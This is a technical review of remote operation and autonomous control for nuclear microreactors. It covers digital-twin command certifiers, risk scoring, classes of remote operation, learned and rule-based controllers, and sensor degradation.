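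Sensor data sent back to the operator go through a similar check. Both twins receive the readings, and each compares a subset with the values it predicts from earlier data. A certifier at the remote centre releases the readings to the operator's screen if both twins find a match. Otherwise the screen shows an alert, and a search for the source of the discrepancy begins.

A year earlier, Ulrich and colleagues described a version in which the twin at the centre checked only incoming data and the twin at the reactor checked only incoming commands. Running every check on both twins prevents an intruder who controls one of them from getting a harmful command approved.

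Safety functions would stay at the reactor. Culler and colleagues give the examples of control rods that fall in by gravity and valves that move to a safe position when the power fails. An operator who loses the link would therefore be unable to monitor or control the reactor, but its safety functions should still work.

### Where the check breaks

The agreement rule lets fewer harmful commands through than a single twin would, but it also blocks more sound ones. As an invented example, suppose that each twin wrongly approves 1 percent of harmful commands and wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound ones, and that their errors are independent. The certifier would then approve 1 in 10,000 harmful commands, compared with 1 in 100 for a single twin. It would also block almost 2 percent of sound commands, because either twin can reject them.

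The first of these figures depends heavily on the two twins making their errors independently. If a tenth of each twin's wrong approvals come from a cause that affects both, a harmful command gets through about once in 900 attempts. If all of them do, the second twin adds no protection.

Both twins could be wrong for the same reason, since they receive data from the same reactor and the same team may well build both from the same model. Suppose both model a heat exchanger as if it were still new. After years of fouling, both could predict that 80 percent power is safe when it isn't, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Comparing their predictions with sensor readings might, if a sensor is in the right place. Ulrich and colleagues noted that engineers still had to develop a way to update the twins as the plant changes and to keep them synchronised.

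Designers could make the twins more independent by using different models and sensors. That would reduce shared errors, but the twins would probably disagree more often, and every disagreement blocks a command or a reading.

Blocking is likely to be worst when the plant is already malfunctioning. Culler and colleagues recognise that a broken component could make the twins' predictions differ from the sensor data, and they expect the twins to diagnose the cause. Until that happens, the operator sees an alert instead of the reading. Suppose one of two cooling fans fails in a gas-cooled reactor and the operator wants to cut power from 80 to 40 percent. The twins still model two working fans, so their predictions no longer match the plant, and the certifier blocks the command. The protection system may then shut the reactor down. The core would be safe, but the town would lose all its heat instead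 of half.

The paper describes no way for the operator to overrule the certifier. An override would solve this problem but would also let a mistaken operator or an intruder bypass the check. One compromise would be to exempt commands that lower the power. Even those can do harm, as MARVEL's engines showed, because cooling a reactor too fast can damage it.

At the least, the operator needs to know why a command was refused. Ulrich and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which automation acted on a faulty sensor and overrode pilots who were trying to raise the nose. A remote operator whose commands keep failing for no visible reason would be in a similar position, although the aircraft's software moved the controls itself and the certifier can only withhold a command. Ulrich and colleagues wanted the screen to show how reliable each reading is and to help the operator cross-check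 it, which seems better than hiding a disputed reading behind an alert.

The certifier also cannot determine whether a command is the one the operator intended. An operator who confuses two reactors might order the wrong one to reduce power to 40 percent. Both twins could correctly predict that this is safe for the equipment, but the town that reactor supplies would get cold. A check against local demand might catch the mistake if the twins model the local grid well enough.

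There is little experimental evidence on how often any of this would happen. *Development and Demonstration Testbed for the Remote Operations and Monitoring of Microreactors* (Oncken, Ulrich and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on SPHERE, a small non-nuclear rig at Idaho that imitates the thermal behaviour of a microreactor. The team ran the rig at steady and changing conditions, both normal and abnormal, and streamed live data to a remote display and a data store. This demonstrated the remote connection and produced baseline data for developing the twins. The experiment tested monitoring, so it gives no error rate for commands or for the certifier.

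Ulrich and colleagues had planned a study in which operators would use a simplified simulator with imitation twins and try to work out whether a problem came from an attack, a lost link, a bad sensor or a broken component. Stevens and colleagues also planned tests with failed sensors and cyber threats. Those experiments would provide much more evidence about operator authority than a successful data stream does.

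### Scoring the risks

Culler and colleagues sorted possible incidents into five categories:

- Physical failures of the reactor or its controller, including failed sensors.
- Failures of the communication link.
- Hostile interference with the link, which can cut it off, alter a command or reading on the way, or expose information.
- Failures of the computers at either end. The team included human error and bad software updates here.
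- Hostile control of those computers, which in the worst case gives someone else the operator's full authority.

They gave each incident a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for consequence, then multiplied the two. The scales, in shortened form, are:

| Score | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely ever to happen | Needs attention, no immediate effect on control or safety |
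| 2 | Likely at least once in 10 years | Needs rapid attention, delayed effect on control or monitoring |
| 3 | Likely at least once in 5 years | Needs immediate attention, affects remote monitoring and control |
| 4 | Likely at least once in 2 years | Needs immediate attention, may affect how the process works |
| 5 | Likely at least once in a year | Needs immediate on-site intervention, may cause physical damage or affect safety |

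Culler and colleagues scored an incident high if it could be either mild or severe. In the slides for their talk, they describe the scoring as subjective and say that independent experts vetted it. Before mitigation, scores ranged from 2 to 20 out of 25.

Multiplying likelihood by consequence hides differences that matter a great deal to an operator. An incident that scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for consequence gets a 10, and so does one that scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. Only the first requires immediate on-site intervention, and at an unstaffed reactor nobody is there to intervene. As rough rates, the two likelihoods are once in ten years and once a year, so equal scores would be right only if the first incident were about ten times as bad as the second. The first involves physical damage to the reactor, which is surely more than ten times as bad as the delayed effect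 on monitoring in the second.

The top score of 20 is also hard to reconcile with Culler and colleagues' conclusion that there were no catastrophic events, meaning events with both high likelihood and high consequence. On these scales, a 20 (likelihood × consequence) must be either an incident that is likely every two years and may damage the plant (4 × 5) or one that is likely every year and may affect how the process works (5 × 4). Both 4 and 5 would ordinarily count as high, though the team may have reserved "catastrophic" for 5 × 5.

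At the other end, the scale barely distinguishes between rare accidents. Likelihoods of 2 and above would all fall into Patterson's most frequent band for MARVEL, which covers anything expected more than once in 100 years. A severe accident expected once in 1,000 years would presumably get a 1 for likelihood and a total of 5, the same total as a yearly nuisance with no immediate effect.

The team scored the risks to compare them and see what mitigation could do, not to give each a permanent score. The scores are useful for deciding what to examine first, but much less so for deciding whether remote operation is safe enough.

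The team then applied the 12 principles of cyber-informed engineering, a Department of Energy framework for designing systems so that digital faults and attacks do less harm. Their measures include backup sensors, separation between parts of the network, limits on what each user can do, and rehearsed plans for a lost link. They plotted the new scores on a chart but did not state them in the text, which therefore gives no range to compare with the original 2 to 20. They call the reduction notable but say high-risk scenarios need further work to reach acceptable levels. This is more cautious than their introduction, where they speak of reducing key risks to acceptable levels.

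The paper and the slides also give different impressions of how the scores fell. According to the paper, the reduction came mainly from milder consequences. Of the seven examples in Culler and colleagues' slides, six make an incident less likely and only one, adding backup sensors, makes it less harmful. The difference matters because estimates of how often someone will attack a reactor are mostly guesswork, and a measure that limits the damage still helps if the estimate is wrong.

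The team concludes in its abstract that standard measures can keep remote operation from being dramatically riskier than local operation. This may be true, but it is a judgement rather than a result of the study, because the team did not score local operation.

The certifiers get little scrutiny. The slides list 28 examples of risks, including hostile control of either twin, human error and an accidental lock-out. Neither that list nor the paper's list of vulnerable machines includes the certifiers, although each certifier is a single server that could block every command or reading. Neither list mentions that both twins could be wrong for the same reason. The second twin appears as a safeguard against the takeover of the first, which is the fault it handles best.

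### Five classes of remote operation

Restricting what the remote centre can access is a more direct way to limit harmful commands. *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* (Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues, 2025) defines five classes of remote operation, each including the powers of the ones before it, and compares them with US security rules.

| Class | What the remote centre can do | Example | Idaho's assessment |
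|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor only | Receive live plant data | Already in use |
| 2 | Start approved programs that run at the reactor | Set power to 90 percent | May be practical |
| 3 | Operate individual non-safety equipment | Adjust a turbine's steam valve | May be practical |
| 4 | Operate equipment that affects safety indirectly | Move a control rod or drum | Probably infeasible |
| 5 | Operate safety-related equipment | Command the protection system | Probably infeasible |

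Security is the main reason for the verdict on Classes 4 and 5. The rules would require the remote centre and the whole communication path to be protected to the same level as the equipment they control, which could be prohibitively expensive over a long distance. Oncken and colleagues also see little reason for Class 5, since safety systems already act automatically and a remote command might arrive too late.

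In Class 2, an operator chooses from a short list of commands, such as setting a power level, starting up normally or carrying out a planned shutdown. The control system at the reactor checks that the plant is in a suitable state and runs a program that engineers have already tested. In the example design, the remote network ends at a device that can pass on only simple electrical signals, with a separate channel for each function. Even an intruder who controlled the entire remote centre could only choose from the list. Local commands override remote ones.

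Oncken and colleagues point out that the commands on that list can still go wrong, because a fault or an attack could start a program when nobody wants it, stop it early, delay it or put it out of sequence. These failures are close to the four kinds of unsafe control action in STPA. The team argues that such failures should not harm safety, because engineers must first show that no listed command can lead to an unsafe state.

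The team considers it unreasonable to expect such proof for a single valve, which would have to be safe to move in every possible plant state. A complete startup program can be easier to defend because it checks conditions as it runs and can abandon the command. But stopping partway may create a hazard. A reactor whose startup program stops at 30 percent power needs a safe way to stay there or come back down, so an analyst should treat the abandoned command as a separate case.

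Class 2 protects the reactor partly by giving the remote operator less authority. The operator cannot improvise an action that is not on the list of validated programs, even when one is needed. Oncken and colleagues expect the list to be short because each program takes work to validate and maintain.

The class numbers do not rank commands by their effect. "Start the reactor" is a Class 2 command, while closing a generator's circuit breaker is Class 3, in which the operator controls the equipment directly. Some equipment is also hard to classify. The report uses control-drum movement as an example of Class 4 but later lists it as a possible Class 3 function, if the designers can show that the reactor's safety does not depend on the drum mechanism.

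In Idaho's example of a safeguard for Class 2, three separate devices receive the remote command, and the control system acts if any two of them agree. With the same invented 1 percent error rates and independent mistakes, this vote would pass a harmful command about once in 3,400 attempts and block a sound one equally rarely. The two-twin certifier passed only one harmful command in 10,000 but blocked almost one sound command in 50. The three devices only confirm which command arrived and do not predict its effects. Three twins could use the same voting rule, though they would still be vulnerable to errors that all three share.

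### What "non-safety" leaves out

Class 3 depends on the claim that the remotely controlled equipment cannot affect reactor safety, even when someone misuses it. That claim might have been false for MARVEL's 2023 design, in which an intruder or a mistaken operator with access only to the generating equipment might have been able to damage the coolant boundary by leaving the engines running after a shutdown. Oncken and colleagues tell designers to verify the claim for each system and to consider physical effects as well as digital connections.

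According to the report, an attack on a well-designed Class 2 or 3 system would probably threaten the power supply rather than the reactor's safety. It cites five attacks on other infrastructure as support. In 2015, attackers cut electricity to roughly 225,000 people in western Ukraine for about six hours. In 2024, someone changed settings at a water system in Muleshoe, Texas, and a tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before the plant switched to manual operation.

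In the water cases, staff at Muleshoe and elsewhere could disconnect the remote system and run the equipment by hand. That is less reassuring for a microreactor with nobody on site, which would not have this option until a crew arrived. Without the remote link, its local control system would have to either keep supplying heat and power or shut the reactor down and leave the town to its backup supply. Designers need to choose between those responses in advance, and the better choice may depend on the season.

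### Remote operation on MARVEL

Idaho's engineers have since applied the classes to MARVEL. *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor* (Oncken and Eggers, April 2026) concludes that only Class 2 may be possible for the reactor as designed. The reactor's control equipment shares a largely undivided network with no outside connections. The laboratory is unlikely to let any external computer connect digitally to that network, even one on the laboratory's internal network, which rules out Class 3.

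A Class 2 system might still work if it used simple electrical signals and the remote centre stayed within the laboratory's network, perhaps in offices in Idaho Falls. Either class might have been possible if the designers had planned for remote operation from the start. Nobody had yet sent MARVEL a remote command, so these judgments are based on network design and what the laboratory is likely to allow.

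GE Vernova has more ambitious plans for the same reactor. In March, Beck and Lu (2026) proposed in *MARVEL* to demonstrate a remote shutdown command and two-way wireless control. They would start on a non-nuclear stand-in, use a one-way analogue signal during MARVEL's first low-power tests, and move to two-way wireless at full power in 2028. They name satellite and mobile-phone services as possible links. They also want to move the backup control room of a conventional plant off site, where one crew could serve several units.

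The last stage of that plan is two-way wireless control. This is difficult to reconcile with the conclusion Oncken and Eggers reached less than two months later, that control should be restricted to simple electrical signals inside the laboratory's own network. Either the plan or the restrictions will probably have to change.

The shutdown command is hard to classify. The Class 2 list includes a planned shutdown but excludes an emergency one, and control of the protection system belongs to Class 5. Beck and Lu describe their command as a non-safety input to a safety function that would not impede that function. The Westinghouse AP1000, a large reactor, provides a precedent. Its ordinary control system can send commands to safety equipment through isolated connections, but the safety system's commands take priority if the two conflict. A remote signal that can only shut the reactor down can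 also do limited harm, mainly an unwanted loss of power and heat. It seems odd to treat such a signal like full remote control of the protection system.

### When the remote operator is a computer

The five classes also apply when no person is involved. An autonomous controller may need more computing power than a small reactor site can house, for instance to run detailed simulations or train a model. Oncken and colleagues would treat a controller that depends on off-site computers as a remote operator, even if it needs little human help. If such a controller acted on safety-significant equipment using decisions calculated off-site, it would need the protections of Class 4 or 5, which the team considers probably infeasible under current rules.

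A developer could avoid this by keeping the whole controller at the reactor. Its decisions would then depend less on the link, but security reviewers would still have to examine software that may be far more complex than anything in today's control systems. The developer could instead let an off-site controller choose only from a Class 2 list, with a tested local program carrying out each choice. That would limit the damage from a bad decision, whether it came from a person, a set of rules or a learned model, but would not prevent one. For example, the controller could choose 60 percent power from a list of safe levels when the town needs 90 percent.

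## How the controller chooses an action, and plant states nobody anticipated

A controller restricted to a list of safe commands still has to choose among them. To choose well, it needs an estimate of the plant's state, a way to predict what each command would do, and a rule for ranking the results. US researchers have proposed several designs. Two use models learned from data, one follows a written list of states, and another weighs probabilities and rewards that engineers supply.

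The designs differ most in how they respond to plant states that nobody planned for. The limited testing so far has used simulated plants and mostly measured how well a controller handled conditions its designers had chosen.

### NAMAC, step by step

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), led by North Carolina State University, recommends actions to an operator, who decides whether to carry them out. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, describe a version for a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor that produced about 60 megawatts of heat. Two pumps push sodium through its core. In the simulated fault, one pump weakens and NAMAC has to work out how much harder the other should run. It goes through six steps:

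1. Diagnosis. A neural network reads the sodium temperature in three places and estimates the peak temperatures of the fuel and its metal cladding, which are hard to measure directly.
2. Listing the options. NAMAC uses this estimate and the limits of the equipment to find the changes in pump torque that are possible.
3. Prediction. A second digital twin predicts how the reactor would respond to each option.
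4. Comparison. NAMAC ranks the options according to preferences that people have set for safety, ease of operation and performance.
5. Recommendation. The operator receives the option with the highest rank.
6. Discrepancy check. NAMAC keeps comparing the plant's behaviour with what it predicted. If the difference exceeds a limit, it treats its own advice as unreliable and sends the operator a cautious instruction, such as to shut the reactor down.

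The twins learned from simulations because there is very little accident data from real reactors. Lin and colleagues generated more than 12,000 simulated events, all variations on a failing pump. Each pump normally runs at a torque of 637 newton metres. In the simulated faults, one pump's torque fell to as low as 44, while the other's could rise to 964.

An earlier version of NAMAC ranked its options only by how far the hottest fuel would stay below its safety limit. This ranking was too simple for EBR-II, whose power falls by itself as the core warms. In one set of simulations, fuel temperature varied by an average of 2 percent and power by 12 percent. When the plant can recover from a fault, the options may all be about equally safe, so the choice depends largely on electricity output and pump wear.

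A set of preferences that works well for mild faults could give too little weight to safety in a severe one, because fuel temperature climbs steeply once the failing pump's torque drops below about 150 newton metres. The climb is steep partly because sodium starts to flow backwards through the pump.

The team's standard for accuracy is also rather loose. It accepts a typical error of up to 5 percent of a quantity's normal value, which is about 30°C for a peak fuel temperature of 606°C. In the main set of training data, the fuel never got more than about 42°C hotter than normal, so a model could miss most of the heating and still pass. The team found much smaller errors in the diagnosis step, at least for faults like those in the training data.

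### When NAMAC's prediction is wrong

If no available option would keep the reactor within its preferred operating region, NAMAC falls back on shutdown. This follows EBR-II's emergency procedure, which required operators to restore normal flow if they could and otherwise to insert the control rods and stop the pumps.

Faults that NAMAC misidentifies as familiar ones are harder to handle. The version Lin and colleagues tested covered only a loss of flow. If a control rod slowly drifted out of the core instead, power would rise and the sodium leaving the core would get hotter, much as it would if a pump had weakened. NAMAC might then recommend running a pump harder, which would cool the core and so raise its power further.

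The discrepancy check might catch this, because the plant would not respond as NAMAC predicted. But the check works only after the action has begun, and a slow drift could stay below the limit for a long time. A tighter limit would catch the drift sooner but cause more needless shutdowns.

The check also depends on what NAMAC counts as an observation. A sensor can measure the sodium, but the diagnosis network estimates the peak fuel temperature. If NAMAC compares that estimate with its own prediction, it is comparing the outputs of two models that learned from the same simulator and could share the simulator's errors, much like the paired twins that check remote commands.

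The table below applies this reasoning to the first five steps. The errors are invented illustrations.

| Step | Possible error | Would the discrepancy check notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | NAMAC mistakes a drifting control rod for a weak pump | Only when the readings move far enough from the prediction |
| Listing the options | The list includes a torque that a worn pump can no longer reach | Probably, once the pump falls short |
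| Prediction | The model leaves out backward flow | Probably, but only after the action has started |
| Comparison | The preferences ignore wear, so NAMAC keeps overworking one pump | No, because the plant does what NAMAC predicted |
| Recommendation | The advice reaches the operator after conditions have changed | Probably, but the operator may already have acted on it |

The comparison step is the most awkward of these because a discrepancy check detects only wrong predictions. It cannot detect a bad choice of action if NAMAC correctly predicted the results.

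Lin, Bao and Dinh (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and software risk analysis for digital twins*, recommend assessing NAMAC's digital twins both from the bottom up, by measuring how uncertain each twin's output is, and from the top down, by analysing the hazards and risks of the software as part of the plant's control system. The paper reviews methods that may suit NAMAC, so it is a starting point for a hazard analysis but does not replace one.

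In tests by Lin, Athe and colleagues, errors in the diagnosis step depended heavily on how well the training data covered the fault, on sensor errors, and on settings chosen during training. A bottom-up assessment of each twin can consider these sources of error, but it could miss the overworked pump in the table, since both twins might be perfectly accurate. Only someone looking at the whole system would be likely to ask whether its preferences were sensible.

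Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024) propose an evidence-based way to judge a digital twin's trustworthiness, and say that it helps to expose subjective judgements. In a separate study, they found that software could recognise data unlike a twin's training data, given suitable methods and thresholds. Idaho National Laboratory has developed a reliability analysis for control systems that include machine learning.

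### A controller with a list of states

Engineers at Oak Ridge preferred written states for the Transformational Challenge Reactor, a planned helium-cooled reactor with a 3D-printed core. *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019) divides the reactor's controller into three layers. The bottom layer uses conventional feedback loops to keep power and temperature at their set points. The middle layer handles larger changes, such as the move from startup to full power. The top layer would search for the best plan among many possibilities, but the team had not decided how to build it.

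The middle layer is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and can make only the listed transitions between them. Reactor procedures already have roughly this form, since operators complete one stage and check certain conditions before starting the next.

Cetiner and Ramuhalli chose finite-state machines because they have a long industrial record, can be tested thoroughly, and can run on simple chips without an operating system. Some of these chips cannot be reprogrammed after installation. Search methods might represent the plant more realistically, but Cetiner and Ramuhalli considered them too risky for the project's tight schedule. The choice was a sensible compromise for this project, but it does not show that a controller with listed states is always safer.

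The controller also has limited authority. It may not override an operator, and when the protection system acts, interlocks lock the controller out until the protective action is complete. Operators could start the reactor and bring it to full power without the controller.

To show how the method works, Cetiner and Ramuhalli borrow a textbook example of a pump, a valve and their controller. The valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The pump is on or off, and the controller has four stages: everything off, valve open, pump running, and pump stopped again. These make 32 combinations, but the system can reach only 12. One sensor detects flow and another pressure.

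Engineers can check every route through a model this small. For instance, they can prove that the controller never starts the pump before ordering the valve to open. They can also look for deadlock, where no further step is possible, and livelock, where the controller repeats a loop it cannot leave.

The same example shows that such a proof does not establish whether the controller can detect every fault on the list. The controller detects a valve that is stuck closed when the pump starts, because pressure rises but nothing flows. It cannot detect a valve that is stuck open, although that fault is on the list, because the sensors give the same readings as they would for a healthy valve at every stage of the cycle.

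The list omits other faults entirely, including failure of the pump. If the pump's motor burned out, the controller would order it to start but detect neither pressure nor flow, which matches none of the listed states with the pump on. A careful designer would add a rule for this, probably an alarm or a shutdown. Without one, the controller might wait. A leak beyond the flow sensor would be worse because the readings could look normal.

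Lists also grow very quickly, since ten components with four states each have more than a million combinations. Cetiner and Ramuhalli say that logic tables cannot cover every condition, and their description of autonomous control includes adapting to unanticipated events. The middle layer can do little adapting, so this would presumably fall to the top layer, which is undecided.

The framework gives requirements and a preliminary list of measurements that would trip the reactor. It does not include a test on a simulated plant or an analysis of how the finite-state machine might choose the wrong action.

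### A controller that weighs risk against reward

A team from MIT, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Oak Ridge designed a program to do the kind of planning Oak Ridge's top layer would need. *Design of Risk-Informed Autonomous Operation for Advanced Reactors* (Golay, Kang and colleagues) describes the program as support for operators, although a program using the same method could act without them.

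The method treats operation as a Markov decision process. Engineers define the plant's possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each result. The program then calculates the value V of each state s:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here a is an action, R is its immediate reward, and P is the probability that the plant ends up in a new state s′. The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In each state, the program picks the action that maximizes the expression in brackets.

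The team tested this on three simulated systems. The simplest was a household water heater with two loops, one of which had a broken pipe. The program could release water from a backup tank, with a penalty of 0.1, or start an emergency pump, with a penalty of 1. The team judged the program's strategy for recovering the lost water to be consistent with human logic.

The second system was a sodium-cooled reactor producing 300 megawatts of heat, far larger than a microreactor. Running at high power wears out a pump motor and slowly deforms the steam generator. The best plan over four time steps was to run at 100 percent power for the first two, to earn more from electricity, and then at 90 percent for the last two, to protect the equipment.

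In the third, the reactor could also supply steam to make hydrogen. The program sent 15 percent of the steam to hydrogen production until 15:00, then switched entirely to electricity when the price rose. It did not switch back when the price fell that evening, because the valve might fail when it moved and the extra income was not worth the risk.

These results are sensible for the problems the team set, but they depend on the values people assign to failures. In the second system, a state with a failed steam generator had a value of −15, and one with a failed motor had −5. Golay and colleagues warn that a cracked steam generator can bring sodium and water into contact, which can be dangerous. Yet the program scores that failure on the same scale as income from electricity.

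An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose running at full power earns 1.0 and has a 10 percent chance of breaking the steam generator, while running at 90 percent earns 0.9 and has a 4 percent chance. If a failure counts as −15, the expected value is −0.5 at full power and +0.3 at 90 percent, so the program reduces power. If a failure counts as −1, the expected values are 0.90 and 0.86, so the program chooses full power. A dangerous failure should probably be a limit that the program is not allowed to approach, whatever the price of electricity.

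In the heating system, the team used the probability of system failure as the measure for accidents and expected reward as the measure for continued operation. It planned to combine the two. Until then, the choice of measure depends on recognising that an accident has started, which may be difficult in an unfamiliar state.

Diagnosis has a similar problem. The team built a network that links eight possible faults in a fan motor at MIT's power plant to four symptoms. When the bearing is hot and the motor is noisy, but vibration and motor temperature are low, the network gives a 99.33 percent probability that the bearing severely lacks grease.

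That figure is much too precise, because experts ranked the faults by likelihood and the team then chose numbers to fit the ranking. The network also has to attribute every symptom to one or more of its eight faults. If the real cause is a ninth, such as a broken temperature sensor, the network will still attribute the symptoms to one of the eight and may give that fault a very high probability.

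The decision program has the same limitation because it has no value for a state that its engineers left out. The software would have to treat the plant as being in the nearest listed state, or stop and request help. The project estimated the risks of particular failures, such as a worn motor or a stuck valve, and separately analysed the risks of programmable control hardware. Neither exercise covered how the decision program itself could create a hazard.

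### Learning to turn the drums

*Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller that, unlike those three designs, learned to choose its actions by trial and error. It received a numerical reward for the result of each action and adjusted itself to increase its reward.

The simulated reactor was based on Westinghouse's eVinci heat-pipe design. The researchers used a detailed model of the core to calculate how drum positions affect criticality and the distribution of power. They trained a faster model on those results, then trained the controller on that model. The controller's task was to find drum positions that keep the chain reaction steady and spread the power evenly over six sections of the core.

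When trained with a method called proximal policy optimisation, the controller kept the measure of uneven power at about 1.002, where 1 would be perfectly even and the limit was 1.02. It also kept reactivity within 0.0001 of zero. In a typical uranium-fuelled core with no temperature feedback, a reactivity surplus of 0.0001 would take roughly ten minutes to double the power, which leaves plenty of time to correct it. Training took about an hour, and each decision took 0.025 seconds.

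The researchers tested the controller under fairly narrow conditions. They left temperature control and changing demand for later work, so the tests do not show what the controller would do after a heat pipe failed.

Oak Ridge's finite-state machine may do nothing when an event is not on its list, whereas a neural network of this sort always produces an output. If a drum jammed, the network could still send new positions to all the drums, and nothing in its output would indicate that the situation was unfamiliar. Designers would have to train the network on jammed drums or add a separate program that checks whether each drum has reached its position.

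### Should rare events be left to the controller?

This makes it look even stranger to leave rare but serious events to an autonomous system, which Ramuhalli and Cetiner think developers may do for economic reasons. Four months earlier, they had assigned such events in the Transformational Challenge Reactor to the protection system, which would shut the reactor down and start removing decay heat if the autonomous controller failed to act.

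Their remark describes a pressure on designers, and its prediction may well be right, because it is impractical to write and test a response to every combination of faults. The responses that people write may also be wrong. *Enhancing the Operational Resilience of Advanced Reactors with Digital Twins* argues that emergency procedures can be biased, because engineers have little data on accidents and their models are uncertain. A controller that can work out a response during the event might therefore do better than a poor procedure or none.

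But likelihood alone is a bad way to decide which responses to prepare. Suppose one fault happens every year and costs $10,000, while an accident happens once in 10,000 years and costs $1 billion. The accident's expected cost is $100,000 a year, ten times the fault's, so a developer who prepares only for the more likely event leaves out the larger risk.

Rare events also happen more often across a fleet when a factory builds many copies of the same reactor. If 500 units each have a serious fault once in 10,000 years, the fleet has one about every 20 years. All 500 may run the same software, so a flaw in how it responds to that fault would be present in every unit.

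Unanticipated plant states also make the controller hard to test. To be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. They could simulate a weak pump that many times, but they cannot simulate an event that nobody has imagined. If they can barely model an event, 3,000 successful runs would mainly show that the controller works in the simulator, not that it would work in the reactor.

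Learning doesn't give a controller special knowledge of rare events either. If engineers can simulate an accident well enough to train the controller on it, they can use the same simulation to prepare and test a fixed response. Without such a simulation, the controller has nothing reliable to learn from. Learning does make it easier to cover many variations of a known fault, as NAMAC does with its thousands of pump failures, but that is very different from handling a plant state nobody anticipated.

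### Confining a learned controller

Designers could give a learned controller a small, well-defined job instead of the hardest cases. For example, it could read only the demand for electricity, the reactor's power and the outlet temperature. Its only output would be a requested power between 60 and 100 percent, which could change by at most 1 percent a minute. Conventional feedback loops would move the drums, and a separate protection system could still shut the reactor down.

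As in Sandia's worst-case analysis, it would be enough to show that the plant can tolerate any command the controller might give while it has authority, but the list of possible commands is much shorter here.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, which combines learned supervisory control with three conventional loops that regulate reactor power and the core's inlet and outlet temperatures. *A digital twin framework for generation-IV reactors* describes a learned supervisor for a fluoride-salt-cooled reactor that also takes the condition of the equipment into account.

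Cetiner and Ramuhalli describe another approach, a BMW self-driving system in which a probabilistic program generates lane-change requests and fixed rules block any that are not feasible in the worst case. Earlier programs without such rules had sometimes broken traffic laws. In a reactor, a learned program could similarly generate power-level requests, with simple rules to check them.

Some of the methods used in those cars would not suit a reactor. When Stanford University's car Junior got stuck, its software gradually loosened the constraints on its driving. A car may have to do that to get past a parked lorry, but a reactor controller in an unfamiliar state should usually have fewer options than normal.

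Even if a controller has only a few possible outputs, its rules have to limit sequences of commands as well as single ones. Requests for 60 percent and 100 percent power may each be safe, but a controller that switched between them every hour would put the core through more than 4,000 heating and cooling cycles a year.

Confinement also has drawbacks. A controller with few inputs is less exposed to false or unfamiliar data, but it may miss something important. The average outlet temperature could look normal while one part of the core overheats beside a failed heat pipe. Adding a sensor for each pipe would help, but every new input creates more combinations to test.

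Limiting the controller to a narrow range of outputs can also turn a partial failure into a complete one, as a blocked remote command could. If damaged cooling equipment can carry only 45 percent of full power, the controller in the example cannot request a level that low, so the protection system shuts the reactor down. The designers could extend the range down to 40 percent, but they would then have to show that the reactor can run safely at every level down to 40.

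Every plant state that the controller is not designed to handle needs a prepared program, a shutdown or a person, who may not be ready to take over. That reduces the staff savings that made autonomy attractive. If a remote reactor shut down four times a year and each restart took three days, it would lose 12 days of output, or about 3 percent of the year. The owner would also need a backup heater that could keep the town warm on the coldest of those days.

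Confining the controller to a set of rules does not remove the need to anticipate plant states. Whoever writes the rules may still assume that a heat exchanger is clean or that a drum will always move. But other engineers can read those assumptions and argue about them, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for now, because published tests of the learned designs cover their performance in much more detail than their failures. A town can buy a backup boiler for use during shutdowns, which is easier than proving that a neural network is safe. Designers could also reduce the number of complete shutdowns by preparing one low-power state, perhaps 30 percent, for the controller to fall back on when its predictions fail but cooling still works. They would have to show that the reactor can reach that state and stay there with damaged equipment,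 but this is much easier than proving that a controller can find a good response to any situation.

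## Degraded sensing and predictions outside the training data

NAMAC estimates the fuel's peak temperature from sensors elsewhere in the plant. If one of those sensors has drifted, NAMAC can diagnose the wrong fault, predict the wrong response and recommend the wrong pump speed. The recommendation could still look reasonable, because each step would follow logically from the one before.

### Measuring a small, hot core

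Ramuhalli and Cetiner listed what the sensors of an autonomous microreactor would have to do:

- Survive temperatures above 550°C, corrosive coolants and, in some designs, fast neutrons.
- Detect changes small enough to matter for control.
- Stay reliable for the life of the reactor, perhaps with calibration while it runs.
- Fit into a small core with little room for instruments.
- Respond quickly enough to follow the plant.

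A thick metal sheath protects a thermocouple, a temperature sensor made of two different metals, but it also slows the sensor's response and takes up space. Heat and radiation gradually change the metals, so the reading drifts. Technicians at a large plant can recalibrate or replace instruments during regular outages, but a remote microreactor will probably run for longer between maintenance visits. An unstaffed site also has no one to check a doubtful reading against a local gauge or notice that a pump sounds wrong.

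Autonomous control needs more information than conventional control, but the core has less room for sensors. Besides temperature, flow, pressure and neutron levels, Ramuhalli and Cetiner want data on the condition of equipment, such as the heat exchanger and the motors that move the controls. They acknowledge that nobody has established which measurements are essential on a first reactor and which would only be useful.

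They also consider gaps in sensor coverage a more important source of uncertainty than drifting or failed sensors. A blocked coolant channel, like a failed heat pipe, could overheat the fuel beside it with little effect on the average outlet temperature.

One way to cover such gaps is with a virtual sensor, software that infers an unmeasured quantity from measured ones. In 2019, Ramuhalli and Cetiner knew of none in use at a nuclear power plant. NAMAC's diagnosis step is a virtual sensor, so faults in the real sensors that supply its data affect its estimates.

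### Lost, drifting, late and false signals

A controller might infer the peak fuel temperature from readings of the coolant's flow and outlet temperature. Those readings can go wrong in four ways.

A lost signal is the easiest fault to detect because the controller receives no reading. The consequences depend on how engineers programmed it to replace the missing value. If it keeps using the last good temperature reading while a pump slows down, it will underestimate how hot the fuel is getting. It could instead estimate the missing value from nearby sensors.

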